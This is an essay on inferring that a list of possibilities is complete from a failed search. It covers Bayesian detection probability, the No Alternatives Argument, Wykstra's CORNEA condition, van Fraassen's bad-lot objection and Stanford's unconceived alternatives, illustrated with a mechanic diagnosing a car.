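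Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, ask what entitles a person to say that pigs don't have wings. She can't plausibly claim to know every creature that has wings, since she might not know whether thrips do. She also can't claim to know every part of a pig, since she may not know whether pigs have an appendix. They suggest a narrower assumption: if she is familiar with a kind of animal, she knows its major body parts. She is familiar with pigs, wings are major body parts, and she knows of no wings on pigs, so she can conclude that pigs have none. When Morbini and Schubert gave this assumption to their reasoning program, EPILOG, it answered that pigs have no wings. They ask that any such assumption be "explicitly stated and practically defensible".

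They also describe a mistake that their program has to avoid. To test whether it would know if pigs had wings, the program might suppose that pigs have wings and then check whether it knows this. The check would succeed, but only because the program had just added the supposition to its beliefs. The mechanic makes the same mistake if she picks a possible sixth cause, say a cable chewed by rats, and asks whether she would have thought of it, because by then she already has. She can run this test only on causes that come to her mind, so she can't use it to check premise 3, which is about causes that don't.

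### The value of a failed search

None of these premises is perfectly reliable. A phone might ring too softly for the robot to hear, for example, and Morbini and Schubert propose handling such cases with probabilities. For the mechanic, let *c* be the probability, before she searches, that her list is complete. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that her search would find a missing possibility if there were one. If the list is complete, she will find nothing. If it is incomplete, she will find nothing with probability 1 − *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the list is complete, given that she found nothing, is

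*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)).

A failed search multiplies the odds that the list is complete by 1/(1 − *q*). The odds stay the same if *q* is 0, double if it is 0.5, and rise tenfold if it is 0.9. A mechanic who starts out 50 percent confident that her list is complete would end at 50, 67 or 91 percent respectively. Unless she was already certain, she can become certain only if *q* is exactly 1. The proofs about checkers and pentagons give a *q* of 1 for their problems.

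Her confidence after the search also depends on her confidence before it. If she initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her list is complete, then finding nothing in a search that had a 90 percent chance of detecting a missing possibility raises that to only about 53 percent.

Bertrand Russell's teapot is a case where *q* is zero. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun, too small for any telescope to reveal. Astronomers wouldn't have seen the teapot even if it were there, so their failure to see it is no evidence against it. People disbelieve in it because it was very improbable to begin with. Talent affects the formula only through *q*, so the best astronomer has no better chance than anyone else of spotting the teapot.

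Philosophers since John Locke have called arguing from the absence of evidence a fallacy, and textbooks illustrate the fallacy with the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extend this approach to other supposed fallacies in *The rationality of informal argumentation* and hold that arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength because of their content. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has the form of an argument from ignorance, but it is a good argument if many careful trials have tested for them.

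Negative results are often weaker evidence than positive ones, and *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives formulas that show when. Suppose half of all candidate drugs are toxic, and a test flags 70 percent of the toxic ones and clears 95 percent of the safe ones. A drug that the test flags is then 93 percent likely to be toxic, but a drug that it clears is only 76 percent likely to be safe. The difference is even greater for lists, because finding one more genuine cause proves that the mechanic's list was incomplete, while a failed search leaves some doubt unless *q* is 1.

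Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people treat negative evidence as a matter of degree. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues, on topics such as whether privatizing public transport is beneficial, and to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from more reliable sources averaged 5.58, compared with 3.21 for less reliable ones. Arguments for a negative conclusion were slightly less convincing than arguments for a positive one, averaging 4.27 compared with 4.53.

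A further experiment, with 72 undergraduates, varied how complete the source was likely to be. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the idea with a staff picnic. If the organizer says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", this is weak evidence that he's coming if nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence if everyone has. The participants judged similar arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and a patient's hospital notes, and their ratings varied with the source. When a library catalogue didn't list a book as missing, they gave the conclusion that it was on the shelf an average rating of 6.16. This argument has the same form as the one about ghosts. But the participants could estimate the coverage of these familiar outside sources, while the mechanic has to estimate the coverage of her own memory and imagination, which is harder.

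*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance don't depend on how likely a search was to find evidence. The presumption of innocence seems to be one, because a court acquits for lack of proof even if a guilty defendant could easily have left none. But an acquittal settles only how the state should treat the defendant, so a similar rule can't help a mechanic find out what is wrong with a car.

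### The No Alternatives Argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory they can't yet test, partly because years of work have produced no rival. String theory, a proposed unified account of matter and forces, is the usual example, since its distinctive effects are far beyond the reach of present experiments. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under certain assumptions the failure to find a rival raises the probability of the theory. They do not conclude that there are no rivals, as a completeness inference would.

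The argument has four variables:

- *Y* is the number of alternatives to the theory H. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about some future experiments.
- *T* is whether H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- *F* (written F with a subscript A in the original) is the failed search: scientists have looked hard and long for an alternative to H and have not found one.
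- *D* is the difficulty of the problem relative to the searchers. It combines how hard the problem is with the cleverness of the scientists and their computational, experimental and mathematical resources.

Without some rule for counting theories, *Y* would be trivially infinite, because changing the ninth decimal place of a constant would make a new theory. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they make the same predictions, or if they differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. They leave finer questions about what counts as a separate theory to the scientists. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, for example, many physicists were confident that some version of the Higgs mechanism was right but had little confidence in any particular one.

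Let *f*(*k*, *j*) be the probability that the search fails when there are *k* alternatives and the difficulty is *j*, and let *t*(*k*) be the probability that H is adequate when there are *k* alternatives. The assumptions are:

- **A1.** Once the number of alternatives is known, the failed search has no further bearing on whether H is adequate.
- **A2.** The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
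- **A3.** *f*(*k*, *j*) never rises as the number of alternatives *k* grows, and never falls as the difficulty *j* grows.
- **A4.** *t*(*k*) never rises as *k* grows, so extra alternatives never make it more likely that scientists have already hit on an adequate theory.
- **A5.** There are two numbers of alternatives, both with positive probability, such that the smaller number makes H more likely to be adequate and also, at some level of difficulty, makes the search more likely to fail.

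Theorem 1 then states that P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), where *T* and *F* now stand for "H is adequate" and "the search failed". The proof rewrites P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) as

½ ∑ *d*(*j*) *y*(*i*) *y*(*k*) [*t*(*i*) − *t*(*k*)] [*f*(*i*, *j*) − *f*(*k*, *j*)],

where *d*(*j*) and *y*(*k*) are the probabilities of difficulty *j* and of *k* alternatives, and the sum runs over all difficulties and all pairs of numbers *i* and *k*. If *i* is smaller than *k*, neither bracket can be negative, by A3 and A4. If *i* is larger, neither can be positive. The product is therefore never negative, and A5 ensures that at least one term is above zero. In short, having few alternatives makes a failed search more likely and also makes H more likely to be right, so a failed search is a sign of both.

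A sceptic may reply that there are always infinitely many alternatives. Theorem 2 allows for this by adding infinity to the possible values of *Y*. It assumes that having infinitely many alternatives makes the search no more likely to fail, and H no more likely to be adequate, than having any finite number would. The result still holds under this assumption and the others, which require the probability of infinitely many alternatives to be less than 1. Dawid and colleagues conclude that only a "dogmatic skeptic" who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives can resist the argument.

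But a sceptic can also resist by rejecting A5. Suppose she thinks that any alternatives would need concepts that nobody has yet. The search would then fail whether there were no alternatives or a million, so *f* would be the same for every number of alternatives and every term in the sum would be zero. She doesn't need any view about infinity, only the belief that the detection probability is zero, as it is for the teapot.

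Dawid and colleagues also show that the expected number of alternatives can be infinite even when a scientist is certain that the number is finite and 99 percent sure that it is no more than five. This happens when the probabilities she gives to very large numbers shrink too slowly. A failed search can make an infinite expectation finite if the chance of failure drops quickly enough as the number of alternatives grows. No evidence can make a finite expectation infinite. If the scientist is certain that the number is finite, a failed search lowers the expectation whenever failure is less likely with more alternatives.

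### Is the list complete, or is the problem too hard?

Dawid and colleagues admit that a search can also fail because the searchers weren't good enough. By A3, failure is at least as likely at high levels of difficulty as at low ones, so a failed search tends to make the high levels more probable. They concede that it may support the hypothesis that the problem is "too complicated for our current science" even more than it supports H. Their argument therefore needs other evidence. They suggest looking at how often similar theories have succeeded in the past, which raises the question of how reliable the historical record is.

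An example with the mechanic shows both effects. She thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that a further relevant cause exists and, independently, a probability of 1/2 that the problem is hard for her. If there is a further cause, her search will miss it with probability 0.1 when the problem is easy and 0.9 when it is hard. She searches and finds nothing.

| | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | Product | After the search |
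|---|---|---|---|---|
| List complete, problem easy | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.33 |
| List complete, problem hard | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.33 |
| Cause missing, problem easy | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Cause missing, problem hard | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.75, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that her list is complete has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.63. If she had started with a probability of only 0.10 that her list was complete, the same failure would have raised it to 0.18, and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.83. The failure would then have been mainly evidence that the problem was hard.

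Completeness and difficulty were independent before the search, but they no longer are. If the mechanic now learns that the problem is easy, the probability that her list is complete rises from 0.67 to 0.91, whereas learning that the problem is hard lowers it to 0.53. She may therefore gain more by finding out how hard the problem is, for instance by asking how often experienced mechanics fail to diagnose this model, than by repeating the same search.

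The reasoner could make up for a problem's difficulty by searching longer if a hard problem is one where each new attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding a missing possibility. After twenty independent attempts that found nothing, her list would be about 94 percent likely to be complete. But attempts by the same person are seldom independent, because she tends to repeat her own oversights.

Now suppose that "hard" means she can't conceive of any cause missing from her list, just as the mechanic who retired in 1960 couldn't conceive of the chip in the key. Her chance of missing such a cause is then 1 on every search. One failed search raises the probability that her list is complete to about 0.645, two raise it to 0.664, and no number of searches can raise it above 2/3. Further searching can only rule out the case in which a cause is missing and the problem is easy. The other three cases,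 two of which have a complete list, were equally likely at the start, and they stay equally likely because she is certain to find nothing in any of them.

In general, let *h* be the probability that a further possibility, if there is one, is beyond the searcher's reach. The ceiling is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*). For a mechanic who starts at 50 percent, the ceiling is 67 percent if *h* is 0.5, 91 percent if it is 0.1, and 99 percent if it is 0.01. A faster mind would bring her to the ceiling sooner but would not raise it unless it also gave her concepts that she now lacks.

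A search by someone else can raise the probability above this limit. Suppose the mechanic has reached her limit of 67 percent and calls in an auto-electrician, who would find four out of five of the causes she can't conceive of. If he finds nothing either, the probability that the list is complete rises to 91 percent. Even if he is no better a mechanic, his search gives her more evidence than any number of further searches of her own, because he overlooks different causes.

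### Objections to the No Alternatives Argument

Assumption A2, that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, is open to doubt because a problem with many strict constraints may have few solutions and also be hard to solve. Frederik Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption and explores the argument's limits.

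Dropping independence can still change how strongly a failed search suggests that the list is complete. In the mechanic's example, suppose that when a cause is missing, the problem is hard nine times out of ten, perhaps because any easy cause would already have been on her list. Her search would then fail to find a missing cause with probability 0.82, so finding nothing would raise the probability of a complete list only from 0.50 to 0.55. If the problem were instead easy nine times out of ten when a cause is missing, finding nothing would raise that probability to 0.85. So she needs to ask how hard the problem would be *if* something were missing, since causes still missing after a competent first pass are likely to be obscure.

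Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, makes the more basic complaint that Dawid and colleagues beg the question by assuming, in A4 and A5, that a theory's probability depends on how many alternatives it has. An empiricist who thinks that only evidence from within a theory's subject matter can support it has no reason to grant this assumption. He argues that scientists don't draw theories like lottery tickets, so one can't simply divide the probability equally among the known theory and its unknown rivals.

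Dawid and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory out of those that fit the data. Scientists often start with a fruitful but false theory, as Niels Bohr did with his model of the atom, and the more false theories fit the data, the more chances there are to settle on one. Van Basshuysen answers that this treats facts about scientists as evidence about the theory, which is what an empiricist disputes. But how people reached a conclusion often bears on whether it is true. A patient who learns that her doctor considered only one of several diseases with the same symptoms has good reason to trust the diagnosis less, even if she doesn't treat the diseases as equally likely.

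Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out the first hypothesis makes the background claim less likely. He then lowers the probabilities of the other four because of this drop, so that eliminating a rival makes them less probable. This counts the same evidence twice, because the ordinary update on ruling out the first hypothesis already accounts for the drop, and it raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses from one tenth to one ninth. His final probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1.

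His underlying point holds despite the faulty example, since A4 is an assumption about how research works and could be false in some fields. If scientists chose better in fields that happened to have many workable theories, more alternatives might go along with a better chance of being right. This problem matters less for the mechanic. Something is stopping the car, so if no cause is missing from her list, the true one is on it. She doesn't need to infer the truth of a particular theory from the number of alternatives, and her inference depends only on whether she would have found any missing cause.

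### Wykstra's condition

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same step from "I see none" to "there is none". In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Rowe could think of no good that would justify an all-powerful, perfectly good God in allowing this. He concluded that there probably is none, which counts against the existence of such a God. This is a completeness inference about the reasons God could have for allowing the suffering.

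In 1984 Stephen Wykstra replied with a condition on such inferences, which he called CORNEA, the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access. Roughly, a person may go from what she sees to "it appears that there is none" only if she can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to her if there were one. Someone who glances into a garage and sees no elephant may conclude that there isn't one, but she can't conclude that there are no fleas just because she sees none. Wykstra thought that God's reasons would be more like the fleas, because an infinite mind would understand goods that people don't, much as parents have purposes that an infant can't grasp. He later called arguments that break the condition "noseeum" arguments, after a midge that is too small to see easily.

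The condition resembles the weaker version of premise 3, since it asks for a reasonable belief that the detection probability is fairly high.

Rowe accepted that people need some such belief but denied that God's greater knowledge undermines it. He argued that even if God would know of goods long before they came about, it doesn't follow that people would fail to recognize them afterwards. His disagreement with Wykstra is therefore about the size of *q*, and the failed search can't settle it, because both of them expect people to find no justifying good if God's reasons are hidden. Wykstra's comparison with parents gives some reason to think *q* is low. But parents who let a child suffer usually try to comfort the child and explain what they can, and Rowe later argued that this makes the comparison support his own view.

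Other critics have attacked the condition itself. Justin McBrayer objected in 2009 that it would rule out much ordinary inductive reasoning. A woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her building and reasonably believes that it has reached the basement, though everything would look the same to her if it had snagged. One answer is that her belief is supported by the fact that bags nearly always reach the bottom, and the absence of any sign of a snag adds nothing. Similarly, a mechanic may reasonably be confident in her list because breakdown records show that one of those five faults explains nearly every breakdown in that model. Even if her search for a sixth was worthless, she can keep that confidence, but finding nothing shouldn't increase it.

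Wykstra's condition is also stricter than Bayes' theorem because it requires that the search would *probably* have found a missing item. Under Bayes' theorem, even a failed search with a 20 percent chance of detecting a missing item raises the odds of completeness by a quarter. In 2012 Wykstra and Timothy Perrine restated the condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which makes it easier to distinguish weak evidence from no evidence. Several weak searches can add up to a strong one if they fail independently, but if every searcher lacks the same concept, adding more searchers does not raise the limit on how much their failure can show.

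## Whether scientists have reason to trust their power to think of the true theory

Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists have reason to think that the true theory is among those they have thought of. A mechanic gets regular evidence about how good her lists of possible faults are, because the car comes back if the fault wasn't on the list. Scientists who theorize about light, heredity or the inside of the Sun get such evidence slowly, sometimes after a century, and in the meantime they have to decide whether to believe their best theory.

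### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often reason by *inference to the best explanation*, comparing the explanations they have for some evidence and believing the best one. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objects that people can choose only among the theories they have thought of, and the winner might be merely "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who believes a theory must think it more likely true than false. A scientist who believes the best theory she has considered must therefore already think that the true theory is probably among those she has considered, and she can't learn this by comparing those theories with one another.

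Suppose a scientist has three theories, and the evidence makes the best of them 80 percent likely on the assumption that one of the three is true. If that assumption has a probability of one half, the best theory is only 40 percent likely. For the theory to be more likely true than false, the assumption must have a probability above 62.5 percent. Her belief in the theory therefore depends on a weaker version of the completeness inference, which requires her list to include the true theory but not every relevant possibility.

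Van Fraassen uses the word *privilege* for the claim that people are naturally disposed to think of the right range of hypotheses, and he finds no support for it. An appeal to evolution, on the ground that creatures with hopeless ideas would have died out, fails because natural selection preserves traits that worked in the past, while a new theory has to succeed in the future. The moths of industrial England became dark because the light ones were easier prey, not because moths began to have more dark offspring. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga suggested that if God made people in his own image, they can expect to be good at guessing explanations. Van Fraassen answers that God might have equipped people to tell love from lust without equipping them to speculate correctly about "demons, quarks, or universals".

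These replies concern talents that people have by nature, but the mechanic acquired hers by working on cars whose faults she eventually found. If scientists have a similar acquired talent, the evidence for it should be how often their lists have contained the right answer, so the history of science matters more than evolution or theology.

Having to choose a theory doesn't give scientists reason to believe that they have thought of the true one. Van Fraassen borrows an example from William James. A walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open, and a fall or exposure would almost certainly kill her. Jumping is reasonable even if she will probably fall. Similarly, a scientist can devote a career to the best available theory without believing it, and a mechanic can start by testing the fuel pump without believing that the actual fault is on her list of possible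 faults.

Van Fraassen also gives a more ambitious argument. Many theories, most of them never formulated, would explain the evidence at least as well as the best current one, and nearly all of them must be false because they contradict each other. A scientist should therefore treat the current theory as a random member of a mostly false class. This argument assumes many rival theories that nobody has produced. In *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, admit that he seems to overstate his case. They do offer one actual rival, David Bohm's mechanics, which makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. But they point out that the bad lot argument doesn't depend on there being many rivals. Anyone who believes the best available theory needs a reason to think that the true theory is among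 those considered, and van Fraassen doesn't have to prove that it isn't.

### A theory and its negation

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, restates the bad lot argument with two premises. The *ranking premise* is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of by likelihood, but can't tell how likely the top one is. The *no-privilege premise* is that they have no reason to think their way of generating theories is likely to produce a true one. Believing the top theory would then be like expecting a runner to win an Olympic race merely because he is the fastest miler in Britain. A ranking is also not enough to act on. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

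Lipton first argues that a scientist does not need to list every rival theory. If she considers a theory T and its negation, not-T, she knows that one of them is true. If she can reliably rank the two by likelihood, the one she ranks higher is probably true, not just the best on her list.

A sceptic might answer that scientists can rank only *contraries*, theories that can't both be true but might both be false. Lipton replies that by ranking contraries, scientists already rank some theories against their negations. Suppose a detective thinks "the butler acted alone" is more likely than "the gardener did it". If the butler acted alone, the gardener is innocent, so she must think the gardener is more likely innocent than guilty. Likewise, if she thinks "the butler did it with a candlestick" is more likely than "the butler didn't do it", she must think the butler is more likely guilty than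 innocent.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, shows why this doesn't help the detective much. Her conclusion is about the gardener, whom she had already ranked below the butler, but her worry is about the butler, whom she ranked first. To settle her worry, she has to compare a detailed story about the butler with the bare claim that he didn't do it, which is no easier than comparing his guilt with his innocence directly.

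Dellsén argues that such comparisons usually fail because a negation explains nothing. Suppose a woman comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all this, and the hypothesis that no one did explains none of it. If she ranks hypotheses by how well they explain what she found, the break-in automatically ranks above its negation, as would any other explanation she compared with its own negation.

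Reasoning with probabilities gives the same result. To judge how strongly the evidence favours T over not-T, a scientist needs to know how likely the evidence would be if T were false. That depends on all the ways in which T could be false, including those she hasn't thought of. Not-T is the catch-all hypothesis for a list that contains only T, and she can't test it, just as the mechanic can't test "or something else".

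Some negations do make definite predictions. If a drug has no effect and doctors assign patients to it at random, the treated and untreated groups should differ only by chance. Random assignment spreads the other causes of recovery over both groups, whether or not anyone has listed them. Lipton's examples include claims that something causes a phenomenon, and his reply can work for such claims, but it is much weaker for a theory of what light is or how heredity works. According to Dellsén, Wray objects in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism* (2008) that the reply would support only some consequence of a theory, not the theory in all its details. Dellsén thinks this misreads Lipton, who put no limit on what T may be. Still, the reply is most convincing in the cases Wray describes, since a trial can establish that a drug works while leaving every theory of how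 it works in doubt.

### Reliable ranking and true background theories

Lipton also argues that the two premises contradict each other. Scientists judge new theories using theories they already accept, which they rely on to understand their instruments, describe their data and decide which ideas are plausible. If most of these background theories were badly wrong, scientists would often rank false theories above true ones, so reliable ranking requires a mostly true background. But scientists once had to think of the background theories too, and accepted them because they ranked them above their rivals in the same way. So if scientists rank reliably, true or nearly true theories must often have been among those they thought of, and the no-privilege premise is false.

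Lipton imagines two isolated scientific communities that are equally skilled at ranking theories. In the past, one had the luck to think of true theories, while the other thought only of wildly false ones. Their rankings of new theories would not be equally reliable now, because the two communities would judge those theories against such different backgrounds. He concludes that scientists "do have the knack of thinking of the truth", though he admits this is somewhat surprising.

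Stathis Psillos, another defender of inference to the best explanation, argued similarly that background knowledge narrows the range of theories scientists need to search. Ladyman and colleagues replied that this assumes the background theories are true, when scientists might need only background theories that are right about observable things. Realists, who hold that science also discovers the truth about unobservable things, argue that the background theories are true, but their best-known arguments are themselves inferences to the best explanation. Lipton suspected that scientists couldn't rank theories reliably if their background theories were right only about observable things, but he didn't argue for this.

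Wray denies that the two premises are inconsistent, and Dellsén explains most clearly why they needn't be. "Reliable ranking" can mean ranking theories by how well the available evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. Scientists may well be good at following the evidence even if their background theories are false, because evidence can be misleading. In the early twentieth century, geologists had good reason to rank fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and the balance of evidence didn't shift until the 1950s or 1960s. Ranking theories by closeness to the truth would require largely true background theories, but a sceptic has no reason to grant that scientists can rank theories this way.

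Lipton's argument rules out the position that scientists are excellent judges of whether a theory is true but hopeless at thinking of true theories. It can't establish that they are excellent judges. Even if it could, a general ability to think of true theories would not show that scientists have thought of the true one for a particular problem. A scientific community might be right about most of chemistry and still lack the concept it needs to explain why the Sun shines.

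Realists usually support privilege with the *no-miracles argument*, which says that science's success would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, treats this as the realist's justification for privilege. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so Ladyman and colleagues' charge of circularity applies to it too. Van Fraassen instead explains the success by the fact that scientists throw out theories that fail. A theory can survive that process by being right about everything scientists have checked so far, even if no one has thought of the true theory.

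### Whether the inference itself is at fault

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that van Fraassen had blamed a form of inference for a fault in its inputs. As Dellsén recounts the argument, no form of inference guarantees the quality of its inputs. Even a logically valid argument can lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false, and a bad list of hypotheses is a faulty input in the same way.

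Dellsén replies with the example of a man who hears scratching in the wall and finds his cheese missing. The man thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. He did hear scratching, and the prank is the best explanation he has thought of, but his conclusion that it was a prank is improbable because he has overlooked mice. So inference to the best explanation, unlike a valid argument, can go wrong even when its premises are true. Even if Schupbach were right about what to blame for the mistake, the man would still need to know whether his list includes the true explanation.

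Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead repairs the rule so that a person who is justified in believing that an explanation is the best of those *easily available* is justified in believing it true. Easily available explanations include those she would reach with a little calm thought, find in a textbook or get from an expert standing next to her. Suppose she wakes to a filthy kitchen and suspects only one of her two flatmates because she is angry with him. The hypothesis that the other flatmate did it was easily available, so she hasn't met the rule's condition and can't conclude that the first one did it.

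Some bad lots seem to survive careful searching. Davey imagines someone looking for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife even the experts hardly know. She searches day and night, in summer and winter, and with hidden cameras, but finds no Bigfoot. "There is no Bigfoot here" now looks like the best explanation, yet she keeps coming across strange plants and animals she didn't expect. Davey says that she isn't justified in believing this explanation, but denies that the case is a counterexample to his rule. He argues that she isn't justified in believing that it is the best available explanation either, because she has no grounds for expecting it to stay the best as she learns more about the forest. He says the same about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which by 1819 explained more than its rivals. Many physicists didn't accept it for most of the 1820s, some because they suspected that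 theories nobody had yet conceived might do as well or better.

Davey's rule avoids bad lots by making its premise much harder to satisfy. The searcher lacks knowledge of the forest, and being a better tracker wouldn't supply it. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the true theory is on the list. A physicist in 1850 had excellent reason to expect Newton's theory of gravity to stay ahead of every available rival, but general relativity wasn't yet available to anyone. Davey can say that the physicist's belief was justified but false. That may be fair to the physicist, but it means that careful people can satisfy the rule and still miss the true theory.

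### Darwin, Galton, Weismann and Kelvin

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) examines the historical record of *eliminative inference*, in which scientists rule out all the theories they have thought of except one and then accept the one that remains. This works only if they have considered all the serious possibilities. Stanford argues that scientists in the past repeatedly overlooked *unconceived alternatives*, theories that fitted the evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody had thought of.

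His main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, summarizes what each scientist missed:

- Charles Darwin proposed that the parts of a parent's body shed particles that produce the same parts in its offspring. He didn't consider that parent and child might be alike because the same hereditary material shaped both.
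- Francis Galton assumed that units of heredity express themselves automatically and grow into the organs they stand for. He overlooked the possibility that a unit's effect depends on its relations to other units, and that hereditary material can direct the building of an organ without turning into it.
- August Weismann thought that cells became specialized by receiving different portions of the hereditary material. He didn't conceive of a process that would leave a full copy in every specialized cell. A liver cell and a nerve cell in fact carry the same genes and use different ones.

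Biologists later accepted the ideas these men missed, so the ideas were serious, not philosophers' fantasies. Stanford picked biology because he expected such failures to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals too, and that scientists should use them as tools without believing everything in them.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated his inability to think of other explanations as evidence that there were none. In "On the Age of the Sun's Heat" (1862), he argued that the Sun had got its heat from smaller bodies falling together under gravity, partly because "no other natural explanation, except by chemical action, can be conceived". The most energetic chemical reaction known would have kept the Sun hot for only about 3,000 years, while gravity could account for 20 million. He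 thought it "almost certain" that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. He also predicted that it would not sustain life for many million years more, unless there were "sources now unknown to us".

The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion. Nobody in 1862 could have listed fusion as a possibility, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Kelvin's exception correctly described what he was missing, and it kept his forecast from being strictly false. But he applied it only to the forecast. A source that could keep the Sun burning in the future might already have kept it burning for ages, so he had the same reason to qualify his "almost certain" claim about the past.

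Kelvin also had a hint that something was missing. Darwin had estimated that the sea took 300 million years to wear away the chalk of the Weald in southern England, and Kelvin used his own figures for the Sun to argue against this. Darwin's estimate was poor, but other geologists also wanted more time than Kelvin allowed. A conflict between two fields is evidence that one of them may have an incomplete list of possible theories, though it doesn't show which one. Scientists can get this evidence without thinking of the missing theory.

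### What the historical cases are evidence of

Ruhmkorff accepts that individual scientists are bad at noticing unconceived alternatives. But he denies that this makes such alternatives likely to exist now, just as people's inability to detect tigers reliably doesn't make it likely that there are tigers nearby.

He also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. Scientists seldom replace a theory with one they had already considered and rejected, so the replacement for nearly every discarded theory is one nobody had thought of when scientists first accepted the old theory. Anyone who studies discarded theories will therefore find unconceived alternatives almost every time, even if such alternatives are rare across science. Darwin, Galton and Weismann also worked on the same phenomena, so at most one of the successive theories of heredity could be true. Ruhmkorff says this reduces the effective sample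 size to one.

The same history could even give scientists reason to trust their current theory. If a field has only five serious theories and scientists have discarded four, the fifth has a good chance of being right, but discarding four out of five hundred would barely raise the chance that the next one is right. Stanford's cases don't show how many serious theories of heredity there are. He suggests that the space of serious theories looks unbounded, but Ruhmkorff finds no evidence for this in the cases themselves.

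Ruhmkorff's criticism counts against the claim that something is missing, but it doesn't support the inference that nothing is missing. That inference requires a high probability that a scientist would think of an alternative if one existed, and Stanford's cases suggest that this probability is low for a single scientist. Ruhmkorff recognizes that realists still have to show that missing alternatives are unlikely.

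Another response is to claim less. Chakravartty (2007) argues that a good answer to the older worry that most past theories turned out false would also answer Stanford. The usual answer is that parts of a false theory can be true and survive into its successors. In *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, Mizrahi describes Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox in the 1790s. Jenner thought that cowpox came from a disease of horses called grease, and that catching it protected people from smallpox for life. Both beliefs were false, but cowpox did protect people. The mistake about horses did not affect whether a parent in 1800 should have a child vaccinated, but the mistake about lifelong protection mattered because people needed repeat vaccinations.

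Stanford replies that partial truth is useful only to someone who can tell in advance which parts to trust. Jenner's contemporaries could have checked that vaccination gave protection by exposing vaccinated people to smallpox. They could find out whether the protection would last a lifetime only by waiting.

### Whether scientists now miss fewer theories

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a scientific community may think of ideas that its individual members miss. Other biologists supplied the ideas that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed within a historically short time. Suppose each scientist has only a 5 percent chance of thinking of a missing theory. If a hundred of them search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. But scientists share textbooks, teachers and concepts, so their searches are not independent, and a concept that all of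 them lack limits the community just as it would limit one person.

Mizrahi gives several reasons to think that scientists have improved. They know their predecessors' mistakes, such as phrenology, which linked character to the sizes of parts of the brain. They have radio telescopes and can build machines as large as the Large Hadron Collider. He compares scientists with chefs, who have no special gift but learn from experience, so the best dessert in a competition is likely to be delicious.

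Scientists can check a theory's predictions, but they can't check it against a theory that no one has conceived. The comparison with a chef leaves out this difficulty, because a chef can taste the dessert, and whether it is delicious doesn't depend on desserts that nobody has made. Better instruments help indirectly by producing results that no listed theory explains, which shows that the list is incomplete, but someone still has to think of the missing theory.

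Stanford (2015, quoted in Muntean 2022, *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*) says that today's scientific communities are almost certainly better than earlier ones at testing theories, but worse at conceiving fundamentally new ones. He blames the conservatism of modern institutions for the decline. If he is right, growing success in testing isn't evidence of a better detection probability, and a field might even become more confident as its search for alternatives narrows.

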